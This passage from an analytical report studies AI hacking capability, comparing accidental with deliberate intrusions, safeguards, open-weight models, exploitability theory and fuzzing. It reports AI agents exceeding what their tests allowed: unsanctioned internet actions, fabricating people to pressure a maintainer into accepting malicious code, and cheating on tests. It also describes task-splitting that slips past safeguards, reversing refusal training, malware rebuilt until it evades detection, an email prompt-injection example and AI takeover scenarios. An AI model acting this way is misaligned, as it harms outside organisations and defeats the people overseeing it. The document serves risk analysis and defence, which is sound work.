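| OpenAI agent in training: the store holding a hidden program | Recreate a software library | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI agent in training: administrator rights on its machine | Publish a post with a set time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the security company's case, the model entered a system it had not targeted, then deliberately went further in. In all the other cases, the model chose a system and worked to get into it, regardless of what it believed the system was. "Accident" therefore describes the people's intentions much better than the models' behaviour. This supports the premise that a user could deliberately aim such a model at a target, since it can already pursue a particular system through many steps.

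### How often agents overstep

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise on simulated networks 122 times, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions (actions outside what the test allowed) on the live internet, spread over 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). The other five models took none in their 44 runs combined.

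In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, so the count mainly covers attempts and other rule-breaking rather than successful breaches.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers. The instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but, as OpenAI noted in its August account, they didn't cover what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means. That mistake can't be the whole explanation, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed.

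The ten runs are not independent events. A single agent carried out most of the actions in one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. A different selection of runs could easily have given a much higher or lower figure.

Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports AISI's figures for a wider category of misconduct, attempted cheating in hacking tests, which covers any prohibited or out-of-scope action taken to complete the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These figures include behaviour much milder than an attack on an outside organisation.

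In September, AISI published a test of supply-chain attacks, which reach a target by tampering with software it relies on. In simulations, GPT-6 Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

OpenAI got the opposite ranking from its own test, which it built after the Hugging Face attack. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks, without the safeguards in its products, and checked whether they went beyond the permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results may be right, because the two tests created different incentives to go out of bounds. But Astra's score of zero on OpenAI's test doesn't mean that it stays within bounds elsewhere.

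Safeguards greatly reduce these rates. In preliminary experiments on ExploitGym, OpenAI replaced the plain research set-up with the harness and standing instructions from its coding product. Its models' tendency to compromise systems outside the task fell by more than 99%. An accidental breach is therefore probably much less likely in normal use of the product than in tests with the plain set-up.

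## What deliberate use needs beyond the ability to hack

To use the models that broke into Hugging Face, a criminal would need access to them. He would also have to get them to comply, and then turn the break-in into money or secrets. The breaches of 2026 are good evidence that a model can pursue a particular system once it has settled on one, so the equal-ease claim is most likely to fail on access, compliance or the rest of the attack.

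### Getting hold of the model

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran an unreleased model, so an outsider would have had to steal it. Criminals do try to steal such models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking extortion operation that tried more than a dozen ways to get a then-unreleased Claude model. At one point it attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but it never got the model.

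Publicly sold models are much easier to reach, even for people who don't want to pay. Criminals steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model at the customer's expense. One hacktivist campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. A stolen key also hides the thief, because the activity appears to come from the key's owner. People who buy cut-price access instead can be cheated. One group claimed to sell access to Claude, but secretly connected its customers to a different model and stole their passwords.

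Anyone can get an open-weight model, so the question is how well these models can hack. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AISI, compared two Chinese open-weight models with older closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from June 2026 did about as well as the best closed models from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

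Open-weight models are also cheap. At the developers' advertised prices, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, DeepSeek's model did worse on that test than a Claude model seven months older.

AISI warned that its estimate couldn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested a stronger Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, shortly before its planned open-weight release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, against 24% for GLM-5.2. This score includes credit for partial progress. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which means making the target run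 whatever the attacker wants. K3 reached it on none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models reached it on 20 on average.

K3 did better on a simulated company network, where it averaged 17 of the attack's 32 steps. Opus 4.6, about five months older, had averaged 16. The lag therefore depends on what the attacker needs. Open-weight models may take only about five months to catch up at attacking a badly run office network, but much longer at writing new browser exploits, especially now that GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on ExploitBench. The institutes called their results preliminary, and the exploit comparison relies on that one benchmark.

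If an unreleased model breaks into a company in July, most outsiders may not have an equally skilled model until the following winter. By then the company may have fixed the flaw, and other defenders will have had months to search their own systems with the better closed models. The access premise is therefore false for most people on the day of the accident, though it may become true later.

### Getting the model to comply

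How easily someone can misuse a model depends partly on the safeguards on their version of it. For their comparison with K3, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models, which stay on in the versions that the public uses. The tests measured what the models can do, but a paying customer who asks for the same exploit may get a refusal. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are reportedly one model with two sets of safeguards. Someone with the more restricted version has to get past its safeguards to get help with an attack that a user of the other version could simply ask for.

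Anthropic found no malicious hacking with any Fable or Mythos model in the period its misuse report covers. Every hacking case it found involved the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. That is some evidence that strong safeguards keep attackers away from strong models, but the company can only count the misuse it detects. Limited access may also explain part of the result, since Mythos Preview went only to selected partners.

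Open-weight models offer much less resistance. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in the joint tests, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally in AISI's tests. A company that runs its own model can monitor conversations, block dangerous ones and ban customers, but it can't do any of this when someone else runs a copy. Training a model to refuse is one of the few safeguards that remain after publication, and people who have the parameters can often reverse it easily. Attackers have also evaded the safeguards on closed models, so safeguards make misuse harder to varying degrees but don't reliably prevent it.

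Safeguards can also work better against misuse than against accidents. Suppose a company asks an agent to write a report from a set of documents, and the agent finds that it can't open them. A filter that checks users' requests has no reason to block this one. If the agent then breaks into the server where the documents are stored, the hacking appears only in its actions, after the filter has approved the request. A thief using the same model to steal the documents from the same server has to ask for the break-in, which the filter can block, or disguise the request well enough to pass.

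A filter has to be very strict to make accidents more likely than misuse. Suppose an agent succeeds in half its attempts when someone tells it to attack, and breaks into something unasked in one run in 23,500, roughly the rate in Anthropic's tests. A filter that stops 99% of hostile requests still leaves the attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per request, almost 120 times the accident rate. Accidents would be more likely per run than successful attacks only if the filter let through fewer than about one in 12,000 hostile requests. Accidents are probably rarer in ordinary work than in hacking tests, so the filter would probably need to be even stricter.

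This calculation overstates the attacker's chances, because a provider can ban him after his first blocked request. He would then need about a hundred accounts to expect one request to get through. Accidents can also outnumber successful attacks, even if an ordinary run is far less likely to cause an accident than an attempted attack is to succeed, because customers start so many more ordinary runs. A safeguard that checks the agent's actions as well as the user's request can reduce both kinds of harm.

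### Who did what in GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code, its programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

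People chose the targets and built the framework that ran the campaign. The framework split each attack into small technical tasks, assigned them to several instances of Claude, tracked progress and combined the results. Each task looked legitimate on its own, so a safeguard that checked tasks one at a time had little to detect. Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source programs that security testers use.

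Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. It mapped networks, found flaws, wrote exploits, tested stolen credentials and sorted stolen data by intelligence value. The operators approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of what to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

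Claude also made mistakes that its operators had to catch. It often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic regards these mistakes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, but that doesn't mean it removed 80 to 90% of the difficulty. An ordinary customer could have had the same model, but not a framework for running it against many targets at once, or a list of the organisations whose secrets a government wanted. Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its lasting access to other teams, who could keep spying after the break-in. The last premise was true for a well-resourced group, whose work Claude made much faster, but it was probably false for most other people in 2025.

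### The attacks of 2026

The following spring, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* announced the first zero-day exploit the company had seen in an attacker's hands that it believed AI had helped develop. The announcement accompanied Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source administration tool, and that the criminals planned to use it on a large scale.

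They had a working zero-day exploit, which used to be the expensive part of an attack. But errors in their implementation probably interfered with its use, and Google reported the flaw to the vendor, which issued a patch. Google says its discovery may have prevented the planned attack. AI can therefore supply an exploit to people who still fail at the rest of the attack.

A Russian espionage group made far fewer mistakes. Anthropic calls it GTG-20006 and says its evidence fits public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, a name for hackers associated with the Russian state. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents researched targets, sent deceptive emails, ran commands on victims' machines and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected one of the group's programs, agents altered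 and rebuilt the program until it was no longer detected. The human operators mainly refined the agents' instructions.

This is strong evidence for the premise about aim. The group wanted information about Ukraine's government and military drones, and it got some. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. To reach particular travellers, it compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, a method Microsoft had independently described in July. But the people involved were professional spies who had their own tools and knew whom they wanted to watch.

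Criminals who will extort any company they can get into need to supply less themselves. Anthropic found several operators it suspects are part of ShinyHunters, a loose group known for stealing data and demanding payment. They typically gave an AI agent a stolen password and a general goal, then let it work out where the valuable data was. The operators often didn't understand the victim's systems. One attack went from a stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, an operator broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

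Anthropic traced one group to Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who ran agents around the clock to look for flaws in security products and network equipment. The agents had the advantage of testing their exploits on private copies in a laboratory. One of these efforts produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The operators also scouted foreign governments, but carried out hands-on break-ins only against victims in China.

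Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". There is good evidence that one person can now do what used to take a team, but weaker evidence that a beginner can. One of the students had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. Anthropic also says it chose its most notable and novel cases, and it doesn't say how many people tried the same things and failed.

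Anthropic separately analysed a broader sample of 832 accounts banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It found that orchestration, which means organising agents and tools into a working operation, now distinguishes high-risk users from low-risk ones better than technical skill does. This changes what an attacker needs, but the need for orchestration skill may not last, since anyone can now download ready-made frameworks that do much of the organising.

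### A whole attack without defenders

Real campaigns combine the work of people and AI, which makes it hard to tell how far the AI would get alone. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" tests this better. It imitates a company network of about 20 machines, and a full takeover requires 32 steps that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in three of ten attempts. By the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, two other results had reached six and seven out of ten. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level tasks that test one skill at a time.

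A long chain of steps magnifies small differences in reliability. If a model has the same chance *q* of completing each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 is *q*^32. The last column of the table gives the value of *q* that would produce each result.

| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks in ten attempts | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---|---|---|
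| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 | not calculable |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 | 93.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 22 | 3 | 96.3% |
| Most capable US models, by July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 | 98.4% and 98.9% |

On this simple model, cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.1% raises the share of attacks completed from three in ten to seven in ten. Real steps differ in difficulty, and models tend to get stuck at particular ones, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, they suggest why the last premise can go from mostly false to mostly true within a few months. A model that needs help at one step in thirty is a tool for experts, but if it needs help at only one step in a hundred, a patient amateur can start again whenever it gets stuck.

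The range also gave the models several things that an attacker would have to find for himself. AISI told them to attack, gave them access to the network and deliberately built in a route to the goal. No defenders were watching, and the models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks once someone had gained access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against strong defences. That may be enough for an extortionist, since many small businesses have weak defences.

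### Nuclear command systems

Nuclear command systems are at the other extreme. Governments generally keep the equipment that can launch nuclear weapons off the public internet, and they require more than one person to confirm and carry out an order. Even an excellent exploit is useless if the attacker can't get it onto the target computer, and for that he would need an insider, a supplier or, like the makers of Stuxnet, years of preparation.

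Controlling one computer would also not give an attacker control of a weapon. He might be able to forge a message on a screen, but the officers who read it would still have to check it against codes and procedures that he may not know. An AI system ten times better at finding flaws would hardly help him pass that check. He might do better to aim for something short of a launch, such as disrupting communications or creating a false warning. He would then have to predict how frightened people would react, which is a different problem from getting into a computer.

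Isolation also protects against accidents. An agent tidying files or taking a hacking test is extremely unlikely to reach a launch system it has no connection to. The equal-ease claim could then be true but unhelpful, because accident and deliberate attack are both close to impossible. That changes if a government puts an AI system inside its own warning or command network. The system would start with access that outsiders lack, as a worker inside a virus laboratory does, and an accident could become much easier than an attack from outside. How well these protections work is hard to judge from public evidence, because the details are secret and differ between countries.

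### Running the same model both ways

A direct test of the equal-ease claim would run one model against one target, with and without an instruction to break in. AISI's results on The Last Ones cover only the first condition, because every model was told to attack, and OpenAI's test with difficult or impossible tasks covers only the second. The two used different targets, so dividing one rate by the other would not show how much the instruction matters. Researchers also couldn't deliberately repeat the attack on Hugging Face without the company's permission, because that would be a crime.

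Testers could avoid the problem by using a simulated network. They could give one set of agents an ordinary task that a locked server prevents them from finishing, and tell a second set to break into that server. The second set's break-in rate would measure how often the model succeeds when it tries. Dividing the first set's rate by the second's would give a rough estimate of how often the model tries unasked, assuming it tries equally hard in both cases. A third set, given a hostile request with the public safeguards switched on, would measure how hard it is for an attacker to get the model to comply.

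The undirected runs would take the most resources. If unprompted break-ins happened once in 23,500 runs, testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. If the agent broke in during a blocked task as often as Mythos 5 overstepped in AISI's hacking exercise, which was in about 21% of runs, 13 runs would be enough. But a task designed to provoke break-ins would exaggerate how often accidents happen in everyday work, so the testers would also have to estimate how often ordinary users set tasks like it.

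## Whether exploitable flaws exist independently of AGI

The AI models that broke into companies in 2026 mostly got in through weak passwords, exposed credentials or faulty software that was there before they arrived. That seems to make the independence claim obvious, because those openings would have been there even if nobody were trying to build AGI. But the claim combines three statements, and the evidence for them is very uneven:

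1. Existence: the flaw is in the system before anyone looks for it.
2. Reach: someone without AGI can exploit it.
3. Coverage: every flaw that an AGI would use is within reach of someone without AGI.

Existence is nearly trivial, since the program in the office building skipped the expiry check from the day the manager installed it, whether or not anybody noticed. Reach is a substantive claim about a particular flaw, and if it is true of even a few serious flaws, AI hacking is dangerous before AGI exists. Coverage is a much stronger claim. The argument that defenders can protect the world from a future AGI by fixing today's flaws depends on coverage, or something close to it, because a flaw that only an AGI could exploit may look harmless to everyone searching today.

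### Secure against whom

Whether a flaw is within reach depends on who is attacking, and cryptographers have long dealt with a similar problem. Most ciphers scramble a message with a secret key, which is a string of ones and zeros. In principle, anyone can break them by trying every key. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A hobbyist whose computer tests 1,000 keys a second would need about 35 years to try them all, while an agency that tests a trillion a second would need about one second. Since the cipher is the same in both cases, it makes little sense to call it breakable or unbreakable without saying by whom. With a 128-bit key, even the agency would need about ten billion billion years to try every value.

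Cryptographers define security against an attacker with bounded computing power. Under one standard definition, a scheme is (*t*, *ε*)-secure if no attacker who computes for at most *t* steps can break it with probability greater than *ε*. This covers every attack that takes at most *t* steps, including attacks nobody has thought of yet.

Software flaws need a similar definition with more terms. A flaw is exploitable by an attacker with a given goal, skill level, time and budget if he has a reasonable chance of using it to reach that goal. Skill needs its own term because an exploit that runs in a fraction of a second can take years to work out. A harmless flaw can therefore become dangerous when attackers become more skilful, even if the code stays the same.

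Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe such a change at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Claude Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview, which came out about two months after Opus 4.6, produced 181 working exploits when the team repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit the next morning. People who can pay for such a model can therefore exploit flaws that they lack the skill to exploit themselves.

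### A machine inside the program

An exploit is a kind of program, which helps explain why exploitability depends so heavily on the attacker. Dartmouth's *What are Weird Machines?* recounts how hackers and researchers worked with this idea for years. Dullien's *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (2017) later defined it precisely.

A programmer starts with an intended machine, which has a set of states and moves between them in response to input. The door machine has states such as "locked" and "unlocked", and a valid pass moves it from one to the other. But the programmer has only a general-purpose computer, so she writes a program that makes it imitate the machine she wants. The computer's memory can be arranged in far more ways than the door machine has states. Most of these arrangements correspond to nothing in her design, and Dullien calls those weird states.

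A mistake in a program can let some input put the computer into a weird state, one the program wasn't designed to handle. The program keeps running and applies operations meant for normal states to the weird one. Each new input triggers another operation, so the attacker's inputs act as instructions for an unintended computer, which Dullien calls a weird machine. An exploit is a program for the weird machine that breaks one of the intended machine's security rules.

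Such a machine is hard to program because its instructions are awkward and the attacker has to work out what they do as he goes along. But it is also hard to show that no harmful program for it exists. Dullien lists several flaws that much of the security community considered useless to attackers until someone exploited them. Carlini and colleagues report a similar case, a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. They might have concluded from reading the code that a standard protection made the flaw unexploitable, but Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit, which revealed that the protection didn't apply there. A flaw's reputation for being harmless is therefore weak evidence that it can't be exploited.

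Small design choices can also determine whether a program has an exploitable flaw. Dullien imagines a server that stores up to 5,000 secrets, each under a 32-bit password, and returns a secret to anyone who sends its password. The security rule is that an attacker can't do better than guessing, so after *n* replies the chance of having a particular secret is at most *n*/2³². Dullien then lets the attacker pause the program once, at any moment, and flip any single bit in its main memory. If the server stores its records as a chain in which each one points to the next, one flipped bit is enough to get the secret. If it uses a plain list instead, Dullien proves that the flip helps the attacker no more than 10,000 extra exchanges with the server would, which adds at most about one in 430,000 to the chance of success.

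That proof applies to every attacker limited to one flipped bit, even an AGI, because it doesn't depend on the attacker's intelligence. But the server is tiny, and Dullien considers such proofs extremely difficult for complex systems. For most real software, nobody knows what a much better attacker could do.

### Twenty-seven years in OpenBSD

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw came from two mistakes in the code for a feature that OpenBSD's developers added in 1998, which lets computers report which pieces of a message have arrived. The first mistake let through an out-of-range number, which was normally harmless. The second could crash the machine, but only if a number met two conditions that seemed to rule each other out. Certain out-of-range numbers meet both conditions, so anyone who could connect to the machine could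 crash it.

The flaw plainly existed, and if Mythos Preview isn't AGI, finding it didn't take AGI. Anthropic's team ran the model about a thousand times on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, and this was the most serious flaw it found there. The successful run cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Finding the flaw required considering two unremarkable mistakes together, and people can follow the explanation once they have it, so the discovery probably never required more than human ability.

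The flaw's age is less informative than it seems, because someone may have found it during the 27 years it went unreported and kept it secret. The flaw only lets an attacker crash a machine, which is useful for taking down a network but not, by itself, for reading the files on it.

Whether an exploitable flaw exists depends on the version of the code. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that began as a mistake made in 2003. According to Carlini and colleagues, the mistake became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers reorganised the code around it. Before that, even an AGI could not have exploited it. After the change, human reviewers missed the vulnerability for 16 years, as did automated tools that feed the program millions of random files.

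### Twenty harmless flaws

Coverage is much harder to defend. Suppose the office building's software contains 1,000 small mistakes, and exploiting twenty of them in the right order opens the vault. None of the twenty is any use alone. Whether an attacker without AGI can find the sequence depends largely on whether he can tell he is making progress. If each correct step gives him something new, he has to test at most about 20,000 possibilities, or 1,000 for each of the twenty places. If nothing happens until all twenty are in place, there are almost 10^60 possible sequences, far too many to try. He would have to understand the whole system well enough to work out the sequence in advance, which may be beyond both people and present AI systems.

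Real chains are shorter. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen examples of Mythos Preview combining two, three or sometimes four flaws to take full control of a Linux machine where it already had ordinary user access. One flaw might reveal where something is in memory and another might let the attacker change it, so each brings a recognisable gain.

But the model, one of the best hacking systems in the world in April 2026, also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger from another machine. It couldn't exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans of the code, because Linux's layers of defence stopped it. A more capable system might find a way to exploit these flaws, or they may not be exploitable at all.

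Defenders have an advantage against a long chain because fixing any one link breaks it, even if they never see the rest, but they have to think that link is worth fixing. Anthropic's procedure ends with an agent that filters out minor problems, and the team reports the most severe flaws first. That is sensible when the software's maintainers have little time, but it would probably leave all twenty links in place.

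An AGI might never need such a chain. While easy flaws remain, it could use the same ones as everyone else, and coverage would be nearly true in practice. But coverage becomes less true as defenders fix the easy flaws. Once they have fixed every flaw within reach of today's attackers, only a more capable attacker could use any that remain.

Protection against those flaws has to come from barriers that don't depend on the attacker's limits. Carlini and colleagues distinguish hard barriers from defences that only make an attack tedious. They expect the tedious kind to become considerably weaker against AI models that can work through such steps quickly. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that autonomous military hacking agents could cause a catastrophe. It recommends analogue backups for critical infrastructure, which would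 help limit the damage even if nobody had found the flaw in time.

### The person at the front desk

A thief can also get into the office building by pretending to deliver a package, because the guard who holds the door for him is part of the system. In *The Coming AI Hackers*, Schneier (2022) extends the idea of hacking to any system of rules, including tax codes, financial markets and democracy. He defines a hack as something that follows a system's rules but subverts their intent. He expects AI to find flaws in social, economic and political systems, and thinks this doesn't require far-future technology.

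Reach is easier to establish for flaws in people than for flaws in software, because confidence tricksters exploited people for centuries before computers existed. It is less clear whether flaws in people exist before someone exploits them. Dullien points out that defining a flaw in a program requires some idea of what the correct program would do, and people have no specification. The guard's employer can forbid him to admit strangers, but she may have hired him because he is helpful. He might hold the door for a stranger on a rainy Monday and refuse on Tuesday, so it's hard to say what flaw was there before the thief arrived.

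Nobody can establish that tests have covered every way a person might be deceived. A more persuasive system might have succeeded with the volunteer who refused malicious code in AISI's July exercise, and no test of him beforehand could have ruled that out. Nobody can patch a person's judgement as they would software, but an organisation can change its rules so that one person's judgement is never enough, as governments do with nuclear orders, and an attacker has to deceive several people at once.

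### Flaws that AI creates

Some flaws exist only because AI systems now write software and work inside it. If one of today's models writes the faulty expiry check, the flaw depends on AI but not on AGI, so the independence claim still holds for it. The claim fails for code that a future AGI will write, because defenders can't find a flaw in a program that doesn't exist yet.

Measuring how many flaws AI adds would require comparing its mistakes with those of human programmers on the same tasks, then allowing for the amount of code each produces. The share of AI-written programs that contain flaws is not enough on its own, because people make mistakes too. If a model made half as many mistakes per thousand lines as people do, but companies produced four times as much code, the number of new flaws would double. The FFmpeg case suggests that how quickly code changes also matters, because rewriting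 old code can make a harmless mistake exploitable. AI may also reduce the number of new flaws. Carlini and colleagues expect that defenders will eventually use models to fix mistakes before new code ships.

AI agents with broad permissions are a clearer counterexample. Suppose the building's manager connects an AI assistant to her email and the door controls so that it can let expected visitors in. A stranger emails instructions that the assistant mistakes for hers, and it opens the door. The lock works as designed, but connecting the assistant introduced a flaw that will last as long as the assistant can't reliably tell her instructions from other text it reads. Programming a weird machine usually takes rare skill, but an attacker can program this one in plain English.

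An AI agent's generality helps create exploitable flaws. A company connects an assistant to its email, payments and doors because the assistant can do many kinds of work, and it would probably give an AGI even more access. Some of the flaws an AGI could exploit would then exist only because people had installed AGIs. Defenders can't search for those flaws today, but they can decide in advance how much access to give any one system.

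### Superpowers and crucial capabilities

Long before AI models could break into companies, writers on AI risk asked which abilities would make a system dangerous. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed hacking as one of six "superpowers" an AI might have. The others were intelligence amplification, strategy, social manipulation, technology research and economic productivity. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with the hacking superpower could steal money and computers, or escape human control.

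Bostrom allowed that an AI might have uneven skills, but he thought it could use some skills to develop the rest. In his takeover scenario, an AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, perhaps develops every superpower it lacks, and then prepares in secret before it acts. Hacking ability on this scale would therefore arrive with general superintelligence or shortly before it. The systems that broke into companies in 2026 were far less capable than that.

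Four years later, the researcher Kaj Sotala dropped the assumption that an AI with one dangerous ability would have them all. His *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* discusses "crucial capabilities" that could lead to catastrophe and could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. In his blog summary of the chapter, he considers an AI that has only the abilities needed to take over the world, and names cyberwarfare, biological warfare and social manipulation as candidates. How good the AI has to be at these depends on the world's defences. Danger, like exploitability, is therefore a matter of both the attacker and the target. Sotala also considers a lower threshold than world domination, where the AI has enough of an advantage to threaten a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more.

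Sotala's position comes much closer to supporting the independence claim. But most of his chapter (also published in Polish as *Rozłączne scenariusze katastrofalnego ryzyka SI*, 2024) is about when AI advanced enough to count as AGI would turn against people. An AI weapon needn't be that advanced or have hostile goals of its own.

AI companies have since built policies around single dangerous abilities. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, uses the term "tripwires" for abilities that could pose catastrophic risks and so require strong and possibly costly precautions. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published relatively detailed frameworks of this type. A model can have a tripwire ability in hacking without being AGI.

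People disagree about how much a hacking AI could do without general intelligence. *Hacker-AI and Digital Ghosts*, a forum post, argues that people could build a specialised hacking AI before AGI, and that it could hide on every device and give its owner lasting global supremacy. A commenter agreed that such a weapon was possible, but doubted that it could hide from so many different devices and detection systems. The commenter thought the scenario fit only a fully general agent, one so strong that occasional detection wouldn't matter. That objection is persuasive against a plan to control the whole world, but an extortionist who wants one company's files could use a far less capable AI.

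Mythos Preview doesn't exactly fit Bostrom's picture or Sotala's. Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic didn't explicitly train the model to find and exploit flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, AI hacking became dangerous before AGI, as Sotala thought it might, but it developed alongside other abilities rather than ahead of them.

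## Hacking ability without general ability

Mythos Preview became good at hacking as its general abilities improved, but a system may be able to hack well without them. Programs that couldn't write a sentence were finding exploitable flaws decades earlier. If a tool needs little general ability to hack, far more people can afford to build or run dangerous ones.

### How a fuzzer finds crashes

A fuzzer is a program that looks for flaws by running another program on huge numbers of damaged inputs and recording which ones make it crash. On the office building's door program, it would work roughly like this:

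1. A person supplies some valid inputs, such as the data from a few working passes.
2. The fuzzer copies one of them and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit, deleting a few characters or joining it to part of another pass.
3. It runs the door program on the result and records which parts of the code ran.
4. If the program crashes, the fuzzer saves the input for a person to examine. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the collection for further changes. Otherwise it discards the input.
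5. It returns to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

A crash often means that the program has read or written memory it shouldn't have, which can be the start of an exploit. The fuzzer has no understanding of this, but keeping the inputs that reach new code makes it far more efficient than random guessing. Suppose the flaw is in the code for maintenance passes, which start with four particular characters, and each character has 256 possible values. A fuzzer that has to guess all four at once needs about 4.3 billion tries on average, or 50 days at 1,000 tries a second. If the program checks the characters one at a time, each correct guess reaches new code, so the fuzzer can keep it and move to the next character. It then needs about 1,000 tries, or one second, provided it changes only the first character that is still wrong.

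Google launched a free service called OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to run fuzzers continuously on open-source software. By Google's count in 2025, the service had helped people find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities in about 1,000 projects.

But a fuzzer detects only crashes and whatever else its operator has set it to check for. It would probably miss the door program's original flaw, because an undated pass doesn't crash the program. Someone would first have to write a check for the rule that undated passes must not open doors.

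### Mayhem and the 2016 contest

In 2016, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest for machines. Seven systems had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, exploit them in their rivals' copies and repair their own copies without human help. Mayhem, built by the company ForAllSecure, won.

Mayhem combined fuzzing with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown, *x*, and works out what *x* must be to reach a given part of the program. If that part runs only when 3*x* + 1 = 2,000,002, a fuzzer may need millions of guesses, but an equation solver finds *x* = 666,667 at once. But the number of routes through a program can double at every decision, so thirty decisions in a row can produce more than a billion routes to analyze. A fuzzer can quickly explore the parts that are easy to reach, and the solver can then find inputs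 that pass the checks where the fuzzer gets stuck.

Mayhem found vulnerabilities, developed exploits and repaired the flaws without a language model. However, *ATLANTIS (2025)*, a paper on the winner of DARPA's next contest, notes that the 2016 contest used simplified programs in a controlled setting. Mayhem finished last against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference that same week.

### Language models join the fuzzers

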